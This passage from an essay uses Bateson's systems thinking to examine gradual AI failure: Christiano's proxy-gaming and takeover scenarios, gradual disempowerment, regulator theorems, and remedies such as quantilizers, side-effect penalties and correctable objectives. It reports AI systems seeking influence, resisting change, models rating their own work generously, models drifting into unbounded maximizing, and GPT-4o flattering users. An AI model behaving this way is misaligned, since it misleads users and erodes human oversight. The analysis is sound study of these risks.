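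Mary Catherine Bateson also wondered how anyone could teach a machine to recognize what knowledge it lacks but needs to deal with a problem well. She thought people learned this later than they learned to solve problems. Machines can learn some of this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large language models could often estimate whether they would answer a question correctly. That helps with questions someone has already asked, but she had in mind ignorance like that of the farmer who sprayed his predators because he had never thought to ask about them.

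She recalled that when her father was arguing about human purposes, people were thinking "more about side effects than about interactions between multiple processes". Two accounts of how AI could go wrong gradually are mostly about such interactions. In both, each company or official may act reasonably, but their choices combine to cause harm.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the American alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not resemble the usual story, in which a powerful system takes its makers by surprise. Half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may eventually seize it. The other half, headed "You get what you measure", has five steps and does not require AI systems to seek influence.

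1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder to learn this way.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so the first kind of goal pulls further ahead of the second.
3. People give AI systems proxies for what they want. These work at first and later come apart from the goals. Police departments lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.
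4. People notice and repair the proxies. As the systems grow more complicated, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI as well, and it too pursues something measurable.
5. Eventually, attempts at large-scale reform run into millions of systems that are each pursuing a simple goal, and people can no longer steer their society.

The difference in the first step is partly speed. A campaign can test persuasion every day, or about 1,460 times in a four-year term. It could find out whether its advice had served Bob well only once, at the end of the term, and it could not rerun those years with a different winner to compare.

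Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone would recognize the failure. People really would get richer for a while, and the systems would also pursue the appearance of prosperity, since it is easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost "everyone" doing anything in the world, meaning mostly AI systems, would not want them to. In a later discussion, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he again described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

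In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post described how they would probably fail if they did fail, not the future he thought most likely. He thought that even then, they would avoid crude errors such as building systems that openly kill people, at least for some time.

### Would people notice and change course?

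People usually notice when an optimizer produces an absurd result. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method of optimization in the 1940s, later used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he stopped planning his diet this way.

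One LessWrong reader used this story to argue that people will learn where machine learning is useful and use it only there, as they did with earlier methods. A reply pointed out that Dantzig could read his menu before he ate anything. A system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone sees the plan, and its mistakes may be harder to notice than the vinegar on Dantzig's menu. The reply is strongest when errors appear slowly, as with a policy that leaves people a little worse informed each year.

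Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, raised a different doubt in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought partial control over AI would be unstable. People whose AI mostly did what they wanted would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation for clicks on social media, but if they had lost the power to reverse such harms, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano partly agreed, writing that a takeover might follow within about a year and that his closing image of humans spreading through the stars with little influence was misleading. The slow decline his post describes would then be shorter but still harmful, because people would lose their last chance to act during it.

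Anyone who calls the failure permanent also has to explain why people would not correct it later. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) suggested five reasons. Competitors may each be worse off if they stop alone, people who profit may block regulation, and the public may be unsure whether things are getting worse. Clarke noted that these three have already slowed action on climate change. Society may also come to depend on the systems, and the systems may resist being changed. He compared the situation to the British colonization of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, trade made people better off at first, and the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

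The analogy is reasonable for the early stages, but the colonists had their own purposes from the start, and the AI systems in this half of Christiano's story need not have any. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Clarke's post that he thought dependency and resistance explained most of the danger. He disagreed with Clarke's claim that AI would be harder to inspect than the people it replaced, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings far more closely than a brain's. Another commenter objected that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but nobody can easily say why Facebook's algorithm showed a particular post. Both are right about the systems they describe, but their comments don't settle what happens when one AI system replaces a whole newsroom.

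### Institutions that stop needing people

People can lose influence even if every proxy is accurate. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems have always needed human work and thought to run. They call this "implicit" alignment and suggest that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

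Companies pay people because they need their labour, and people spend their wages on things they want. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at about 60 per cent for over a century, though many estimates show it falling somewhat since 2000. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has given them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictator needs police willing to carry out his orders.

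When a government treats its people badly enough, they evade taxes, work less, leave or refuse orders, and the loss gives it a reason to treat them better. This is a negative feedback loop in Bateson's sense. If AI can do the people's work, the government loses less when they refuse, so the loop weakens even though nobody has changed the constitution.

Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of all income in tax, and a general strike stops wages but nothing else. The table shows how much tax revenue the government would lose from the strike as AI enlarges the economy.

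| Situation | Total income | Wages | Tax revenue | Revenue lost in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 100 | 60 | 30 | 18, or 60 per cent |
| AI does more, and wages rise | 300 | 75 | 90 | 22.5, or 25 per cent |
| AI does nearly everything | 300 | 15 | 90 | 4.5, or 5 per cent |

In the second row, workers earn more than before, but their threat to strike is less than half as powerful. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment" and think prosperity could hide it. In the third row, wages have collapsed, and people may struggle to buy land, energy or food that AI companies also want. The table understates the change, because a strike today would also stop most machines, while automated machines would keep running.

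Culture has a similar check. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, so harmful beliefs have lasted only when enough people survived to pass them on. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could spread beliefs without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example, "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour can travel from one AI system to another through human writing, but people still did most of the spreading.

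Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because the failing one can also influence the healthy one. A company that has become rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. A government could protect people with an income paid out of AI profits, but they would then depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Competition would also discourage firms and armies from keeping people in charge, since those that did might lose to those that didn't.

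Bateson found it merciful that Mr. Smith could not leave his whole mind outside the boardroom. Kulveit and colleagues similarly attribute much of the safety of a state to officials who use their own judgement and soldiers who can refuse an order. If an AI system replaced Smith, that protection would be lost unless the system's makers had built in something like it, which they might do. An AI adviser that considered the river as well as the profits could be wiser than Smith is as a director. But the company would choose the adviser, and the company would be under the same pressure from rivals and investors as before.

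### A bad measure or a broken loop

Christiano's account is closer to Goodhart's law. Profits and public confidence go up while the things they stood for get worse. If people could measure exactly what they wanted, his third step would fail and the rest would not follow. His fourth step, though, involves a loop in which people keep correcting the proxies until the corrections become too difficult. The gap between the proxies and what they stood for grows without limit only after that point.

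A perfect measure would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment. Even if each company knew exactly what its customers wanted and provided it, using AI that did precisely what the company asked, the workers it no longer needed would still lose income and bargaining power. The company would be like the farmer in the earlier comparison of measures and loops, who counts his pests correctly but sprays their predators too. Kulveit and colleagues also make a claim closer to Goodhart's law, that where markets and governments already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

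Bateson's explanation of why people miss loops applies only partly. An employer who replaces a clerk sees the saving but not the small loss of pressure on the government. In Bateson's terms, he is acting on an arc of a circuit. But he might still replace the clerk if he saw the whole circuit because, like a boat owner in a shared fishery, he would change little by holding back alone.

### Resistance, oil money and pensioners

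*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) applies Bateson's complaint to those who write about gradual failure. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios such as gradual disempowerment contain only positive feedback. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have usually fought over new technologies. He would add movements for and against AI, countries that take different paths, and people who refuse to use it. He gives special weight to expectations. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers hurry to withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause an abrupt social break, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists.

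This description is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues' paper. They discuss votes, strikes, boycotts and protests, which are all negative feedback, and their main claim is that AI will weaken these. But they spend more effort on why these feedback loops would fail than on how people might react beforehand. In the second row of the table, a strike still costs the government a quarter of its revenue, which is more than most governments could ignore. Much therefore depends on whether people become alarmed while refusing to cooperate still has force, and neither paper estimates that timing.

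Jedlička's historical example also gives mixed support. He uses modern weapons to show that societies and technologies shape each other, and he borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Yet as he tells it, the atomic bomb led governments to spend more on military science, which is positive feedback. His argument gives good reason to doubt any single smooth path, but less reason to expect a better outcome, since he thinks the conflict itself could be among the worst disruptions.

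Oil states provide a more direct test of the premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and often become less answerable to them. Norway is an exception, with large oil revenues and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that, in general, growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Even if oil has this effect, the comparison with AI is limited because oil states still need human soldiers and police, whom AI might also replace.

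Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote and because working people expect to grow old. So once people have rights, they can keep them without being economically useful. One could answer that pensioners live among millions of workers who share their interests, and that nobody has tried to run a democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position. Even so, the example shows that people who stop being economically useful don't lose their influence unless their vote weakens too.

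### Are companies replacing people yet?

American firms are steadily adopting AI but are far from handing the economy over to it. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same question, according to two August 2026 reports, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Almost four fifths of firms still did not report using it. The survey is also a poor measure of how far AI is replacing workers. A firm that uses a chatbot to polish its letters and one that has dismissed half its staff both count as users, so the number of users could rise whether AI is helping workers or taking their jobs.

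Companies that build AI have gone much further. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure was under 1 per cent in February. If the 26 per cent figure is roughly right, the human role in this one field has shrunk within six months, and the field helps determine how quickly AI improves elsewhere.

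There are good reasons to treat this figure with caution. Anthropic sells Claude, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Such a rating is a proxy, and a model may rate work like its own too generously. "Leads" also covers work that Claude does under human supervision, so people at the company can still check and stop it. The figure measures a share of the work, not jobs lost, and a company can give its AI more to do while hiring more people. Software research is also unusually easy to hand to a language model because nearly all of it happens on a computer.

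Kulveit and colleagues care most about how much would stop if people refused to take part, and neither number measures that. A laboratory where Claude leads a quarter of the research might stop without its human staff, because they still choose the problems and approve the results, or Claude's quarter might continue without them. To find out, someone would have to record which tasks continue when people are away or refuse to work, and the Census Bureau does not ask firms about that.

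## Remedies: wisdom, flexibility and better feedback

Even if someone recorded which tasks continue without people, a government or a company would still have to decide how to respond. Near the end of his 1968 paper, Bateson hoped that love, the arts, contact with nature and religion might correct conscious purpose, remedies that had little to do with records. Others have tried to improve the feedback while keeping the purpose.

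### Love, art and humility

Bateson put love first among the remedies. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between an "I-It" relation, in which a person treats something as an object, and an "I-Thou" relation, in which he meets it as another being. Bateson thought people could have an I-Thou relation with a society or an ecosystem, because both are structured in some ways like living things. He did not explain how this would help. Perhaps someone who loves a forest notices things about it that are no use to him, and one of these may be the link his plan left out.

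Bateson valued art because it uses more of the mind than consciousness alone. A painter may intend to sell his picture, but while he paints he relies on skills and feelings he could not put into words. On religion, he quoted the Book of Job, in which God answers Job, a pious and successful man, by asking whether he knows when the wild goats give birth. He was more cautious about nature, writing that contact with it breeds wisdom "perhaps—sometimes".

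The first remedy Bateson had proposed in London was humility, which he presented as a scientific conclusion rather than a moral rule, since people are only parts of larger systems. He had tried LSD but doubted that psychedelic drugs would give anyone wisdom. Pure dream, like pure purpose, seemed to him "rather trivial". He wanted people to combine the conscious and unconscious views of themselves, which he thought was harder than switching from one to the other.

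Bateson gave no evidence that his remedies, which include contact with nature, love and religion, improve decisions. The German foresters who planted spruce made their mistake despite spending their working lives among trees. Love can also narrow a person's attention, as when a parent bribes a school to admit their child. Religion did help farmers in Bali manage pests and water, but the water temples did this by setting planting dates.

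Guddemi defends the correctives with a remark by his teacher, the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, that knowledge "can never replace respect" in dealings with ecosystems. His reason is that nobody will ever have a model good enough to guide people's decisions in every case. That is a good argument for caution, but a herder who respects his pasture still has to decide how many animals to keep on it, and in Moxnes's experiments figures for lichen growth helped people most.

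### Flexibility

Bateson offered a more practical idea in October 1970, at a small conference with planners from the office of John Lindsay, the mayor of New York. He defined flexibility as "uncommitted potentiality for change", meaning the unused room that lets a system absorb a disturbance. Following Ross Ashby, he assumed that every variable in a living system has an upper and a lower limit, beyond which there is discomfort, then illness, then death. A variable near one of its limits has little flexibility left. Because the variables are linked, others can no longer move without pushing it past that limit, so they lose flexibility too.

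Bateson's example of flexibility is an acrobat on a high wire, who stays up by constantly moving his arms and falls if someone ties them. He thought American law was doing something similar by fixing the details of people's behaviour while more basic things drifted. He added that an acrobat who is still learning needs a net, because he has to be free to fall.

A queue shows how quickly a system can lose flexibility. Suppose one doctor sees patients who arrive at random and whose consultations vary randomly in length. In the simplest model, if the doctor is busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait is four times the length of an average consultation. At 90 per cent it is nine times, and at 95 per cent nineteen times. A manager who judges the clinic by how busy the doctor is will see his figures improve as the waits grow, until a small outbreak of flu overwhelms the clinic.

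Bateson saw that spare capacity tends to get used up. When a city widens a road, for example, more people drive on it. He concluded that a planner must create flexibility and then stop people from using it up, and he admitted that such advice would have to be "tyrannical". He also thought that people lose freedoms they never exercise. Keeping spare capacity, such as empty hospital beds, costs money, but he gave no way to measure flexibility or to decide how much of it is worth paying for.

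Bateson was least convincing on population. He counted the refusal to put up with epidemics and famine, "the age-old correctives for population excess", among the causes of the trouble. But the birth rate was more flexible than he thought. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

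### Can a part control the whole?

Bateson told his London audience that people are only part of larger systems and that "the part can never control the whole". Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, seems to support him. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as a formula:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V* stands for variety, the number of different states something can take, measured on a logarithmic scale. *D* is the set of disturbances, *R* the regulator's responses, and *E* the variables the regulator tries to protect. *K* is the variety that passive buffers, such as thick walls, absorb. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby as saying that "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose there are eight possible disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit). Without buffering, the outcome will vary among at least four states (2 bits).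 A buffer that absorbs 1 bit would reduce that minimum to two.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes, but often the outcomes are the same or the difference doesn't matter to anyone. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it keeps a room comfortable in almost any winter weather. The walls smooth out sudden changes, people tolerate a degree either way, and the thermostat can act repeatedly. Ten decisions to switch on or off give 1,024 possible sequences. So one part of a system can control a chosen variable, but it cannot hold the whole system constant, because it has to change its own state to keep that variable steady. This claim is more modest than Bateson's, and it follows from his own point that one variable stays constant only because others change.

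*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) would help Bateson's case more, because its claim seems to mean that nobody can control what they do not understand. In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the regulator's response and the state of the rest of the system together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimizes their entropy. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 split has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

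Conant and Ashby start their proof by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes meets the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by using the response that leads to the more common outcome more often and the other less, so it was not optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

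This is a very minimal model. The rule may assign the same response to every state, as it would in a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever anyone does. The example thermostat in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* measures the temperature outside. It needs a setting for each temperature, but no representation of the clouds and wind that produced it. Predictable outcomes may also be bad, since a heater that always holds a room at 50 degrees produces an outcome with zero entropy.

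Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they describe these as unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, writes that their claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. The proof shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state of the system. In Wentworth's repaired theorem, the regulator has to store what it learns before it finds out which of many tasks it will face.

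Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator by changing what counts as a model. They call a regulator good if, from at least some starting states, it keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range for ever. An observer can then always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the regulator updates as its sensors react. But the beliefs may be as trivial as "anything could be happening", and they depend on what the observer has decided to call acceptable.

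Part of this argument still holds and is useful. To get the same result under different conditions, a planner must vary his response wherever the same response would give different results. He therefore needs enough responses, and enough information to tell those conditions apart. A farmer, for example, has to know whether predators are controlling his pests, because that changes what a spray will do, but he does not have to understand the whole valley or himself.

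Bateson later went further and suggested that there may be no one-sided power, since even a dictator responds to reports. This has troubled family therapists, who took up many of his ideas but also meet families in which one person can hurt another. Palmer (2024), in *Gregory Bateson, Fourfold Vision and the Myth of Power*, reviews several attempts to rescue the claim. In the clearest, Guddemi defines power as an asymmetry in which one side has to adapt to the other more than the other adapts to it. On this definition, Goebbels had to listen to his spies but still had enormous power over the people they spied on.

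### The purpose of being less purposive

Anyone who sets out to become less purposive has adopted another purpose. Guddemi writes that Bateson placed the desire to fix things in "a kind of Taoist double bind", a reference to the Chinese tradition that praises acting without striving.

Falling asleep presents the same difficulty. Nobody can fall asleep by effort, but anyone can turn off the light and lie down, and most people then manage to sleep. The philosopher Jon Elster calls states such as sleep "essentially by-products" because they come only to people who are busy with something else. A planner could likewise spend a week in a forest without trying to learn anything for his plan. Bateson did not want to abolish purpose. His painter still hopes to sell the picture, and he wrote that wisdom may require people to correct the narrow purposive view "somehow".

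The difficulty is greater for organizations. A company that sends its directors into the woods to improve their decisions is treating the forest as another means to an end. It will want to know whether their decisions improved, and will probably cancel the trips if profits fall.

Bateson raised a related problem in a passage that he added to his New York paper after the conference. Hundreds of officials would have to carry out a plan over decades, and he asked whether its designers should add incentives that would make people do the right thing for the wrong reasons. He advised against hiding the reasoning in this way, because he thought the ecological ideas behind a plan mattered more than the plan. This advice is hard for a city to follow. A driver who buys an efficient car to save money reduces pollution as much as one who buys it for ecological reasons, and there are far more drivers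 of the first kind. But when fuel gets cheaper, drivers who only wanted to save money lose their reason to keep an efficient car.

### Does the critique counsel inaction?

According to Guddemi, Bateson was deeply sceptical of activism, even when its targets deserved it, and preferred conversation and careful inquiry to urgent action. Yet he also called the investigation of conscious purpose urgent, because of dangers ranging from insecticides to the possible melting of the Antarctic ice.

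Bateson's conduct answers part of the charge. In March 1970 he wrote testimony for a committee of Hawaii's state senate in support of a bill to create an Office of Environmental Quality Control, and the bill passed. He argued that technology, population growth and mistaken ideas about humanity's place in nature were driving the environmental crisis, and that each made itself and the others worse. He thought correcting any one of them would be enough, but that the ideas were the only place to start.

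Bateson opposed the "ad hoc" measure, which relieves a symptom and lets the cause grow. His main example was DDT. It killed insects that spoiled crops and spread malaria, but an industry grew up to make it, the insects became resistant, and their predators died. He said the world had become "addicted" to it. He also told the senators that in medicine, relieving symptoms is sufficient only if the disease is certain to kill the patient or will cure itself. That is wrong, because insulin has kept people alive for decades with diabetes, which it does not cure and which would not have gone away by itself.

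The history of DDT after 1970 also counts against Bateson. He wrote that it was "reasonably certain" that all fish-eating birds were doomed. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The bald eagle, which lives largely on fish, increased from a little over 400 known nesting pairs in the contiguous 48 states in 1963 to almost 10,000 by 2007. Legal protection of the birds and their nests also helped. The ban was an ad hoc measure against a single chemical, and it worked without a new philosophy of nature, although Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had already changed many people's minds about insecticides.

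So the critique does not require inaction, and Bateson himself took action. He was wrong to expect so little of limited measures. Stopping a known harm usually requires less knowledge than introducing something new, though stopping can also do damage if the system has come to depend on what is being removed, as a drinker's body can come to depend on alcohol.

### Policies as experiments

The most direct way to look for a missing loop is to change something on purpose and watch what happens. In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed this into adaptive management, in which managers of a fishery or forest treat each policy as an experiment.

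Careful records are not enough, as a small example shows. Suppose a stock of 50 units of fish grows by 10 a year, and the fleet catches all 10. On one theory, the sea could hold at most 100 units, and 10 a year is the largest sustainable catch. On another, it could hold 200 and would sustain a catch of 13 a year if the stock were allowed to reach 100. Both theories predict that the stock will stay at 50, so decades of accurate counts would not show which is right. If the fleet halves its catch to 5, the stock should eventually rise to about 85 on the first theory and 179 on the second (assuming that growth follows a parabola, as with the lichen).

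Australia ran an experiment of this kind off its north-west coast in the 1980s. Valuable fish had declined since foreign trawlers arrived, and Keith Sainsbury and his colleagues wanted to know whether the boats were just catching too many or whether their nets were also tearing up the sponges and corals where the fish lived. The authorities closed some areas to trawling and left others open. The valuable fish and the life on the seabed began to recover where trawling stopped, but kept declining where it continued. This suggested that damage to the seabed had contributed to the loss of fish, which the researchers could not have learned from catch records alone. The authorities later favoured trap fishing in part of the region.

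Such successes are rare. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994, which covers federal forests in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, set aside ten areas for management experiments. In a 2003 review, George Stankey and colleagues found that little experimenting had taken place there. In 2007 Walters himself reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management around the world and judged most of them failures, because the managers never carried out an experiment. He blamed the cost of monitoring, officials' reluctance to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. The fishery example suggests another reason, since the fishermen would lose half their income for years to answer a question that other people had asked.

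Adaptive management therefore supplies the missing feedback loop, and it works where people practise it. It is less useful against harm that is slow or irreversible. Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator that waits for an error can never be perfect, because the error has to happen first. In their example, a cow's body makes more heat if its blood cools, but in an icy wind the nerves in its skin trigger the extra heat before the blood has cooled. Governments dealing with something like CFCs need a similar way to detect a threat and respond before the harm occurs.

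### Electricity meters and factory emissions

In her 1999 essay on "leverage points", the American systems analyst Donella Meadows tried to rank twelve places where a small change does most to alter a system. She put numbers such as tax rates near the bottom, and thought they got most of the attention but seldom changed much. She ranked the strength of feedback loops higher, followed in ascending order by who receives information, the rules, the goals, and the beliefs from which the goals arise. Bateson's hope of changing how people think belongs near the top of her list.

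One of her examples is a group of Dutch houses that were identical except that some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall. Families who passed the meter every day used about a third less electricity. The loop from using power to paying for it had always existed, and the meter in the hall made it visible. She heard the story second-hand, however, and later trials of home electricity displays have usually found savings of only a few per cent.

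Another example is an American law of 1986 that made factories publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. Meadows reported that emissions had fallen by 40 per cent by 1990, although the law set no limits. But the factories had supplied those figures themselves. When Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared such reports with government air monitors in 2006, they found that large reported falls in lead and nitric acid did not match the monitors' measurements. Publishing the figures created a feedback loop between factories and their neighbours, but also made the figures a target. Better information can provide missing feedback, but it needs an independent check to avoid becoming a wrong measure.

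Her ranking rests on long experience with models rather than a count of interventions. It also gives little help to someone making a decision, because the highest-ranked points are the hardest to change. A government can change a tax, but nobody knows how to change a society's beliefs by next year.

### Good enough instead of best

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people in a complicated world cannot find the best option and should look for one that is good enough, which he called "satisficing". De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, apply this to the models that governments use to make predictions, arguing that such a model only needs to beat what the organization does now. One of their cases is a system for reducing the number of people held in jail before trial, which the developers compared with the courts' existing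 rule. They say the system led to a smaller and fairer jail population.

They distrust the "best" model for a reason close to Bateson's. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases come first, the scores affect which witnesses its staff interview and what evidence they analyse. Those cases then produce the data for the next model. The best model for last year's cases may therefore perform poorly on the cases it helps to create. Because of this loop, they recommend testing a model on data from later periods than those it learned from, and keeping people involved in judging its effects.

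Aiming for good enough limits the damage from a wrong measure, because optimization stops before the proxy diverges far from the goal. This works only if the standard stays fixed. An office that adopts each new model as the baseline and then demands an improvement on it is maximizing in small steps. Comparing new models with the old rule also gets harder over time, because nobody can observe how the old rule would have performed unless some courts keep using it.

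A further problem is that a powerful AI system that accepts any plan reaching the standard could choose an extreme plan as readily as a mild one. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, for example, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take. If ordinary actions do an average of 1 unit of harm, the best tenth can do an average of at most 10, even if all the harm is concentrated there. A maximizer has no such limit. But the quantilizer's limit depends on how much harm ordinary actions do, so it gives little protection when common practices, such as spraying a field, are themselves harmful.

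### AI goals with an optimum

Another approach is to give an AI system goals that have a best amount, as calcium in the blood does. For each goal, the designer penalizes the square of the distance from a target, rather than rewarding the system for more of something. Suppose a system has 14 units to divide between two needs of 10 units each. Giving 10 to one and 4 to the other brings a penalty of 36, while giving 7 to each brings a penalty of 18, so the system scores better by balancing the two. This approach drops the assumption, made in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, that more of every good is always better.

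In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested whether language models could keep to goals like these in simple simulations that ran for many steps. In some, the models had to keep one or more quantities near a target. In others, they had to harvest a resource without exhausting it or balance several aims. The models usually understood the task and often began well. They succeeded to the end in some runs, but in others they later started to increase a single quantity without limit, neglected the rest, and rarely recovered.

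Pihlakas and co-authors think these failures show an underlying bias towards maximizing one thing, since random confusion would have produced more varied mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a model starts to repeat its own moves when it has a long record of them in its context. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the tests show that this failure can happen but not how common it is now. They also show that writing a target into the instructions does not guarantee that a system will keep to it.

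Even a decision-maker who never aimed beyond a target could overlook a feedback loop. If the farmer in the pest model wanted exactly 40 pests and had 50, he would still spray, and would still end up with more.

### Limits on side effects

Designers can also penalize an AI system for making changes that its task does not require. In a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues tested in 2020, the system loses points whenever an action alters its ability to achieve another, randomly chosen goal, compared with doing nothing. A robot that smashed a vase while crossing a room could no longer do anything that needs the vase, so the penalty gives it a reason to go around. In a simulated world of growing and decaying patterns, systems trained this way completed their tasks about as well as others and disturbed fewer of the patterns in their path.

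A penalty on side effects helps protect goods that a measure leaves out, without anyone having to list them. It helps with a missing feedback loop only if the system has learned that the loop exists. A pesticide-spraying robot that had not learned that predators keep pests down would not count a later rise in pests as a side effect of its spraying. The penalty also applies to good changes, so it would count against a vaccination campaign, which changes a great deal compared with doing nothing.

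### Objectives that people keep revising

The remaining proposal is to let people go on correcting the goal. Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* quotes Wiener's warning, argues that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want and treat their corrections as information. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and the owner allows only good actions, the average is 6. The robot gains by leaving the decision to him, which it would never do if it were certain of its goal. If he decides wrongly a share *e* of the time, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if he is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

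That calculation is about an ideal robot, but developers do revise the measures they use in training. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that their models improved when they collected new human judgements about once a week and retrained the proxy on them. The new judgements cover kinds of answers the model has only recently learned to give, where an old proxy is most likely to be wrong.

OpenAI had to make a faster correction in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with an extra reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later explained that the extra reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had therefore added a wrong measure and weakened a working control. People caught the problem quickly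 because the flattery was visible in every conversation.
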